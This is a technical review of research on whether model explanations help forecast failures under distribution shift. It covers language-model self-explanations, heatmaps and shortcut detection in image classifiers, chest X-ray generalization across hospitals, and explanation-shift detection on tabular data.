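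In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to explain the decisions of other agents. Both people and language models predicted those decisions more accurately from its explanations than from explanations by models trained in more standard ways.

In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) instead asked three language models to explain 91 recorded failures in two simple games, Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander. Every prompt stated that the agent had failed and included its last moves. GPT-5 graded the explanations, including its own, on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, but nobody used them to make predictions.

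One part of the experiment does bear on forecasting. When Suntharamoorthy and colleagues removed the name "Lunar Lander" and reversed how the prompt presented the game's state, the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while those from DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 may have been relying on memorised facts about a famous game. Explanations based on such facts could be unreliable for an altered version of the game, because the facts describe the standard one.

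### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as readers. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) did this under a distribution shift, because a reader can often predict familiar cases by interpolating between examples. GPT-4 read another model's answers to yes-or-no questions, along with explanations, then predicted that model's answers to new questions that included unfamiliar details. Averaged over 12 topics, none of the four explanation methods improved GPT-4's predictions over seeing the answers alone. Its predictions did improve when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be true, so the methods' poor results were not simply due to GPT-4 being unable to use explanations.

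*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports better results for explanations that newer models give of their own answers. It measures the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If a reader's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 30%, because the reader gained 6 of the 20 percentage points available. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But the new cases were similar to the originals. They came from the same datasets and differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age.

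Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five reader models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which is closer to forecasting failures. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five AI readers, which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

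A language model may also barely use the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of the classifier's answers were wrong. A model that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would score 50%. Models that received only the task description and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have anticipated at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about it. Adding explanations brought only small gains for most models. When the researchers hid the category names to force the models to use the explanations, the best explanation was one that revealed the hidden names.

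A language model asked to predict how an agent will cope with an altered game of Pong could likewise rely on what it knows about Pong, including published experiments on the frozen opponent. Its predictions may then be so accurate without the explanation that the explanation could improve them only slightly.

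## Image classifiers with planted shortcuts

Image classifiers don't act in an environment, but they take little compute to train, and an experimenter can plant a shortcut in the training images, much as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels. Editing the images, for example by removing a watermark, then corresponds to changing the environment. Because the experimenter knows which models depend on the planted cue, these experiments can measure how often an explanation method reveals a shortcut and how often it raises a false alarm.

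### Snow and a source tag

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Two were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Nearly half the students had thought of snow without any explanation, probably because the two mistakes were a strong clue.

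In the second example, nobody had planted the shortcut. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a deep neural network and an older type of classifier, both trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels to produce a heatmap. For horse pictures, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

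Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" response but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmaps, unlike the photographs alone, had therefore shown which of the two accurate models would fail.

In both examples, a person could see the cue and recognize it as irrelevant. The same team missed a less obvious cue when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. The deep network was recognizing aeroplanes partly by the padding that filled out each photograph to a square. They found this only with SpRAy, which sorts many heatmaps into clusters so that a person can examine each cluster for an odd strategy. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

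### From a detected shortcut to a forecast

Anyone who detects a shortcut can predict that removing the cue will lower accuracy and that reversing it will lower accuracy further. Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common categories using only a cue that matches the correct category in 98% of images. The classifier's accuracy will be 98%, but it will fall to 50% if the cue appears at random and to 2% if the cue points to the wrong category in 98% of images.

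Delzer and Bender (2026) trained one of the networks in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* to judge whether a small square was dark or bright. The brightness of the background matched the answer in 98% of training images, and the network behaved almost as if it used only the background. It scored 97.5% on held-out images with the same correlation, 51.1% on a test set without it, and 1.8% on the worst of the four combinations of square and background.

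The size of the damage is harder to forecast. Delzer and Bender also trained a network to recognize blond hair in portraits, with the person's gender as a cue that again agreed with the label 98% of the time. Its accuracy averaged 72.7% across the four combinations of hair and gender, and was 38.2% on the worst one. Gender is a more complex cue than background brightness, so the network probably relied on it less. A real shortcut may also do almost no harm. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) introduces Segment Attribution Tables, a method for summarizing heatmaps by image region, which revealed a shortcut with minimal impact on accuracy.

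Some methods allow more specific predictions. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes BEE, which scores how strongly a model associates a concept with a category the concept doesn't cause. The researchers used these scores to predict which wrong category a large image model would choose if they added a certain object, property or activity to a picture. In all three scenarios they present, the model recognized the correct category significantly less often and became more likely to choose the predicted wrong one. However, three chosen scenarios aren't enough to establish how often such predictions fail.

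### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who does not already suspect a particular cue. They trained models to estimate age categories from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. In each task they added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one category. For example, they added the tag to hand X-rays in the pre-puberty category.

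They then checked that each model depended on its artefact. They added the artefact to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other categories, then measured how often the prediction switched to the category the artefact had accompanied in training. Models that switched more than 85% of the time counted as shortcut models. Clean models had to switch less than 10% of the time for every category and all three artefacts.

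The experiment covered three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues used plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network).
- Concept activation starts with example images of a concept that the user chooses, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. It finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these images from others, then measures how much moving in that direction raises a category's score.
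- Training-point ranking orders the training images by how much each one influences the model's error on a particular test image.

The researchers measured the visual similarity of heatmaps with a standard index. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores across the four heatmap methods on hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the artefact.

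| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model and ideal map, artefact present | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, artefact absent | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, artefact present | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Clean model and ideal map, artefact present | 0.46–0.61 | not given |

The first row covers a user who knows the artefact and picks images that contain it. Heatmaps located the tag fairly well but not the blur. (Another table in the paper's appendix lists much higher scores for blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a differently named measure, so these figures need some caution.)

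The second row covers a user who doesn't know about the artefact and looks only at ordinary images. High similarity means the shortcut model's heatmaps look normal and give no warning. Guided backpropagation, the best method for locating a known tag, did worst here, at 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so those methods' heatmaps differed between the two models. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. That seems reasonable, though the scores alone don't prove it, because a difference between two heatmaps doesn't tell the user what is wrong, and two clean models might differ as much.

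The last two rows concern false alarms. Heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. In the dog task, the plain gradient maps of clean models were slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of shortcut models (0.71). A user who assumed that removing a highlighted tag would change the prediction would have been wrong about every clean model. False alarms are a more serious problem for forecasting than missed shortcuts because they undermine the positive findings too.

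Concept activation raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method distinguished shortcut models from clean ones, but it did poorly on blur even when they tested for it explicitly. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the models for any artefact. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

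Training-point ranking helped when the user started from a test image containing the artefact, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. It could also give false reassurance. A common check is whether the top-ranked images share the test image's category, and shortcut models did better on it than clean ones.

All these methods have trouble if the test image lacks the artefact. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) proposes drawing the heatmap on influential training images instead, where the artefact may still be visible. The researchers tested this with a coloured square in the corner of dog photographs, varying the share of training photographs that contained it from 0% to 100%.

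Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew about the possible artefacts. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
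|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the shortcut model only if they knew about the artefacts and saw concept activation scores. Explanations still helped a little when participants hadn't been told about the artefacts. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the shortcut model a median of 3 and the clean model 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. An answer of 3 indicates doubt, but it doesn't identify an artefact or a change that would make the model fail.

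### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human reader with a classifier, to separate whether explanations contain useful information from whether people notice it. The classifier receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it depends on a shortcut. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 50%.

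To obtain enough explanations, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones for each artefact. They used 70 of each to train the classifier and the other 30 of each to test it, so it had to judge models it had never encountered. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of explanations. D is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of the ideal, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

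They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artefacts: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The table shows the hardest case, in which the image neither contains the artefact nor belongs to the category that the artefact accompanied.

| Shapes and artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 59.0% | 86.0% | 57.8% |
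| dSprites, stripe | 68.9% | 82.9% | 59.6% |
| dSprites, noise | 61.0% | 70.7% | 65.2% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.7% | 84.4% | 63.6% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.4% | 64.5% | 56.6% |

Every result is above 50%, and heatmaps were nearly perfect on 3dshapes, although the researchers saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in them. They conclude that explanations contain substantial information about shortcuts, but that people often can't perceive it. This fits the earlier finding that heatmaps of shortcut and clean models differ even on ordinary images.

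The classifier may have detected some general effect of training on altered images rather than the shortcut itself. Even a perfect heatmap of a shortcut model should highlight only the shape when the artefact is absent and the category is unrelated.

To apply this method to a single model, a practitioner would first have to train a large set of reference models for the same task, half of them with the artefact, which requires knowing what the artefact is. Someone who knows that could more simply add the artefact to some test images and see whether the predictions change. A classifier trained on many artefacts might also recognize models with a new one, but Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each artefact. Even if a classifier correctly showed that a model uses a shortcut, the forecast would be vague, because it wouldn't identify the cue or the change that would do harm.

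### Training a model to produce better heatmaps

If heatmaps can reveal a shortcut, developers might try to remove it by training the model until its heatmaps look right. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this approach, called explanation-guided training, on models that had to recognize clothing pasted onto unrelated photographs. The shortcut was a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image, and it matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images.

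They compared four additions to ordinary training. One also trained the model on copies of the images showing only the clothing, and another trained it to be uncertain when the clothing was covered. A third penalized attribution outside the clothing in the model's gradient heatmap, and a fourth rewarded a match between the heatmap and the clothing's outline. A fifth version combined all four.

On average, the objectives that acted on heatmaps raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the cue appeared at random. Training on clothing-only copies made the heatmaps only modestly more plausible but improved accuracy the most, by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked best for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which are easy to separate from the clothing, and less well for the colour cast. Dembinsky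 and colleagues chose the strength of each objective by accuracy on the randomized test, so a developer without such a test might see smaller gains.

They also measured reliance on the shortcut directly:

preference for clothing = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone.

A model that scores 40% with only the clothing visible and 90% with only the patch has a preference of −50 points (clothing accuracy minus patch accuracy), and would perform poorly without the patch. Training on clothing-only copies shifted models towards clothing most reliably. Penalizing or rewarding the heatmap during training produced smaller, less consistent shifts, even when it made the heatmap much more plausible.

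The gain in plausibility also depended on the explanation method. It was largest for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are similar to the heatmap used in training. It was less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the image. A developer who checked only gradient heatmaps would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

When the patch matched the correct label 95% of the time, the combined version made the model more accurate without the patch, increased its reliance on clothing and produced more plausible heatmaps. But the heatmaps became less faithful, as measured by how quickly the prediction changed when the most highlighted pixels were altered first. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the heatmaps towards the clothing more than it shifted the model's reliance. The original heatmaps looked less plausible, but they highlighted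 the patch, which supported a correct forecast that the model would fail without it.

### Which detection methods now do best?

Recent benchmarks test different tasks, so there is no common ranking of explanation methods. The methods do very well on simple, visible cues, but much less well on cues that are complex or that nobody suspects.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort training images by whether they contained the cue. The sorting was nearly perfect in most groups when the cue was background brightness. When the cue was a watermark of varying opacity on portraits, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there. SpRAy produced no usable groups when the cue was gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same. SpRAy also grouped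 tissue images by a black bar and portraits by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that the researchers had not intended, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

Counterfactual explanations are more promising for finding cues nobody suspected. A program alters an image as little as possible until the model changes its answer. If the answer changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the watermark becomes more opaque and the mouth stays the same, the model is using the watermark. A person only has to judge whether the altered face is smiling and doesn't need to suspect the watermark beforehand. The altered image also shows a specific change that causes an error, although the program finds that change by testing altered images on the model.

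Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds such images to the training data with their correct labels. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that CFKD outperformed alternatives on five datasets without prior knowledge of the cue. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, it achieved the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine settings. It raised accuracy on the square-brightness task from 51.1% to 94.5%, but did not help in one of the tissue-image settings. Bender also helped develop CFKD. The comparison used a network trained on balanced data in place of the human judge. These scores measure how well a method repairs a model, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it detects shortcuts.

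For classifiers that combine images and text, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much each prediction depends on the image and on the text, and flags individual predictions that depart from the model's usual pattern. It detected planted shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.987 on handwritten digits and 1.000 on medical data, but a rival method, InterSHAP, did about as well (0.985 and 1.000). At its stricter threshold, it caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of text shortcuts with no false alarms. The test groups started with only 10 or 15 inputs each. The method might miss a shortcut the model uses so often that it has become the usual pattern.

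*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether an explanation reflects how much a model relies on a shortcut. As the planted shortcut became more useful, the model's accuracy without it fell, so a good method should have assigned less importance to the real concepts in the image. Of the methods compared, only the paper's own did so consistently on both datasets. But the test used only four levels of shortcut strength.

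Other methods require the user to name an attribute they suspect is a shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's heatmaps with those of two reference models. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and the other learns the original task from data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. If the audited model's heatmap resembles the attribute model's after accounting for the balanced model's, the audited model may be using the attribute as a shortcut. An earlier version, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), makes this comparison for a whole dataset. The newer method groups individual images, and can find subsets that contain a large share of the model's errors. This could help auditors who already suspect an attribute, such as which hospital took an X-ray,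 but it won't alert them to one they haven't considered.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) examines models that rely on particular spatial frequencies, which describe how finely brightness varies across an image. The researchers search for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a model to recognize a category. A heatmap would work poorly here because the cue is not in any one part of the image.

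## Chest X-rays: do heatmaps flag errors at a new hospital?

Shortcuts arise naturally in hospital data because hospitals differ in their equipment, their procedures and how sick their patients are. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking these images by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai above NIH, gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

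An analyst could have foreseen this drop by comparing the hospitals' pneumonia rates in the training data. When Zech and colleagues resampled the images so that 5% showed pneumonia at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network's AUROC was about the same on new images from those hospitals (0.739) as on images from Indiana (0.732). When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but 0.641 on images from Indiana.

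Heatmaps were partly misleading. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognize which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps were brightest over a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network had many other cues. In an average NIH image, about 36 of the 49 cells in its final grid each identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Someone who saw only the heatmaps might therefore have overestimated how well covering the token would hide the hospital.

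*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Heatmaps for these networks often highlighted the left-right markers. Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the markers. The heatmaps were right about this cue, but they came after the networks had failed. The paper also warns that some shortcuts still work at a new hospital. For instance, networks can recognize a patient's sex at both sites, so a good score at a second hospital doesn't prove that a network relies on signs of disease.

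### Better heatmaps without better performance

If suspicious heatmaps accompany bad generalization, one might hope that sensible heatmaps accompany good generalization. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from this assumption and ended up doubting it. They trained networks with several methods that discourage the use of anything outside a region experts consider relevant. They then measured how well each heatmap matched that region:

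overlap = area in both the region and the highlighted part ÷ area in either.

On artificial images with a planted corner cue, networks with better overlap also had better AUROCs. This did not hold on real X-rays. In one task, 90% of the pneumonia cases in training came from X-rays taken in one direction through the body, and the test set reversed this. A standard network scored an AUROC of 0.20, far worse than guessing, because it had learned the direction. ActDiff, which penalizes the network if its internal activity changes when the pixels outside the region are shuffled, raised the AUROC to 0.68 but lowered the overlap from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask, which penalizes gradients outside the region, gave better overlap than the standard network but an AUROC of only 0.49.

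The heatmaps were somewhat informative. Standard networks trained without the misleading correlation had higher overlap than those trained with it (0.10 against 0.05 in the pneumonia task, and 0.42 against 0.33 in a task about enlarged hearts). However, the test images also differed, and a hospital with only one network can't make this comparison. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small samples and large shifts.

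Some hospital cues have no location for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast distinguish positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. The same check found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Two networks at three sites

These studies concern whether a network as a whole generalizes, but a radiologist who sees a heatmap beside a prediction needs to know whether that particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps help radiologists tell. They trained two networks on NIH images. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer,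 which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They then tested both networks on images from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

A decision here is one network's answer to whether one X-ray shows a given finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. A flag is a decision that the finding is present.

| Site | X-rays | Findings | Decisions per network | Wrong flags, DenseNet | Wrong flags, ViT |
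|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | 12 | 262,008 | 64% | 66% |
| Stanford | 720 | 8 | 5,760 | 47% | 49% |
| Hanoi | 3,000 | 12 | 36,000 | 57% | 63% |

That makes 303,768 decisions per network. With about half to two thirds of the flags wrong, a good warning signal would have been valuable.

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each heatmap to a single number, its enrichment:

enrichment = share of attribution inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers.

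If 60% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 40% of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. If the chest filled 60% of the image, it would contain 60% of the attribution even if the attribution were spread evenly.

A program outlined the chest region around the lungs and heart. Enrichment should fall if a network relies on a token in the corner of the image. But the measure is coarse, because a map that highlights a healthy part of the lung can score as high as one that highlights the disease. The maps often highlighted the wrong place. On a set of Stanford findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the correct outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for ViT,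 compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

Enrichment had to compete with two measures of confidence that need no explanation. One was the decision margin, the distance between the network's probability p and the threshold t above which it reports the finding, on a logarithmic scale:

margin = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(t ÷ (1 − t)).

With a probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, the margin is 0 − (−1.39) = 1.39. The other measure was how much the output changed when the researchers flipped the X-ray left to right.

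Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues committed themselves to three hypotheses:

1. For the same finding, heatmaps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the confidence measures improves the detection of errors at a new hospital.

### Heatmaps changed, but did not identify the errors

DenseNet's heatmaps partly fitted the hypothesis that concentration falls at a new hospital. Enrichment was lower for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and it wasn't clearly higher for any. The difference disappeared in the pooled results because the hospitals had different mixes of findings. ViT's heatmaps changed in both directions. Pooled enrichment rose by 0.203 at Stanford, while in Hanoi enrichment fell for four findings and rose for two. A change in the heatmaps therefore had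 no consistent meaning that a hospital could act on.

Enrichment was also poor at separating correct flags from wrong ones. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means correct flags tend to score higher. "Confidence" combines the margin with the mirror-image check, using weights the researchers fitted on a separate half of the NIH patients.

| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Confidence | Confidence plus enrichment |
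|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

At the home hospital, DenseNet's enrichment was no better than guessing, while the margin scored 0.646. Adding enrichment to confidence raised the AUROC for flags by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site. The margin was a modest but useful signal. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were wrong, but the error rate was 42.1% among the half with the largest margins and 50.3% among the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

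Enrichment carried some information about DenseNet's flags in Hanoi, where it scored 0.618, but adding it lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the fitted detector gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, so the negative weight counted against the flags that were more likely to be correct. When the researchers refitted the detector on labelled Hanoi cases, the weight became positive (+0.348), but adding enrichment then improved AUROC by only 0.009, which could have been chance. Enrichment from LIME and SHAP also went from chance or below at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

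The mix of findings among correct and wrong flags probably explains much of this reversal. Suppose that maps for enlarged hearts always have higher enrichment than maps for another finding, and that each hospital has 100 flags of each kind. If 30 of the heart flags and 40 of the others are correct at the home hospital, enrichment has an AUROC of about 0.45. If 60 and 20 are correct at the new hospital, the AUROC is about 0.71. Yet enrichment doesn't help to tell a correct heart flag from a wrong one at either hospital. In the real data, DenseNet's median AUROC within single findings was also close to chance, at 0.51 for the NIH and 0.53 for Hanoi. Differences in labelling may also have contributed. Panels of radiologists labelled the images from the other sites, but a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there were probably right.

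Heatmaps did better on missed findings, where the network had reported nothing. For DenseNet, missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives at all three sites. The heatmap measure's AUROC at Stanford was 0.300, or 0.700 with the ranking reversed, about the same as the margin's 0.697. Most of these missed findings had strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The detector fitted at the NIH hardly used this signal, but refitting it at Stanford raised the AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to refit the detector, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use them to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores instead.

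Another summary of the heatmaps might have worked better than enrichment, but it would still depend on the heatmaps, which can get worse on unfamiliar data. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) examined Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs of wild animals. A standard measure of the heatmaps' faithfulness fell from 0.778 at familiar camera locations to 0.584 at new ones, and some heatmaps highlighted tree branches even when the network named the animal correctly.

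### Why the map is not a second opinion

A bright heatmap beside a confident prediction can look like independent support for it. In DenseNet, a short calculation shows that it is not. The network's last feature layer is a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with 1,024 channels in each cell. The network averages each channel over the grid, multiplies each average by a weight for the finding in question, and adds up the results. Let Aₖ(i) be the activity of channel k in cell i, wₖ the weight, b a constant and N the number of cells. The score for the finding, before the network converts it into a probability, is

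z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(i).

A class activation map applies the same weights to each cell separately, without averaging:

M(i) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i).

The order of addition makes no difference, so the score can be rewritten as

z = b + (1/N) Σᵢ M(i).

The score is the average of the map plus a constant b. For this kind of network, Grad-CAM produces the same map up to a scaling factor, with negative values set to zero. A strongly positive score therefore requires strongly positive cells in the map, whether or not the patient has the disease.

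The only information the map adds to the score is location. With four cells, the values 8, 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 2 both average 2, but only the first map highlights a particular place. Enrichment measures location, and for flags it was almost unrelated to the margin, with correlations between -0.15 and 0.15, so it could have supplied new information about errors. It mostly didn't, because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map is bright there too.

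ViT has no averaging step of this kind, so the calculation doesn't apply to it. Enrichment in its LIME and SHAP maps was no more helpful, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

### Catching errors is different from forecasting the harmful move

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could flag individual errors after a change, as Tuesday's monitor does in the warehouse example and runtime monitors do for real robots. Nobody used heatmaps from the NIH to forecast whether the model would do worse at Stanford or Hanoi, or on which findings. The negative result is strong evidence against using this measure to flag individual errors, but it leaves open whether some explanation could have supported such a forecast.

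The worst failure would have been hard to forecast from heatmaps. DenseNet caught 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or about one case in 121. It could still rank Stanford patients by likelihood of edema, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the threshold chosen at the NIH was too high for Stanford's images. A heatmap depends on the score and not on the threshold, so no heatmap from the NIH could have revealed the problem. Heatmaps beside the flags at Stanford would not have helped either, because at most seven of DenseNet's 480 flags there were for edema.

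### Explanation shift across a population

A measure that can't identify single errors might still reveal that something has changed across thousands of cases. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, developed a detector for this purpose. It works on tabular data, such as census records, and needs no correct answers for the new cases:

1. Compute SHAP attributions for held-out cases from the training source.
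2. Compute them for the new cases, using the same model.
3. Train a second classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
4. Measure its AUROC on cases it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means the explanations have not detectably changed.

Unlike a comparison of the raw data, the detector ignores changes in columns the model never uses, because their attributions are always zero. The second classifier's weights also show which features account for the difference. When Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from other places, Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of the place-of-birth feature.

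The detector was compared with seven alternatives. An artificial test gradually increased the correlation between two features while keeping each feature's distribution the same. The detector's output tracked the change almost exactly (a correlation of 0.99). Checking each input separately missed the change (0.01), but comparing the model's predictions before and after did nearly as well as the detector (0.97). Another test added growing numbers of people from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data. Here the detector scored 0.98 and the simple check of the inputs scored 0.99. The detector was the most consistent method over the two tests, though its lead over comparing predictions was small.

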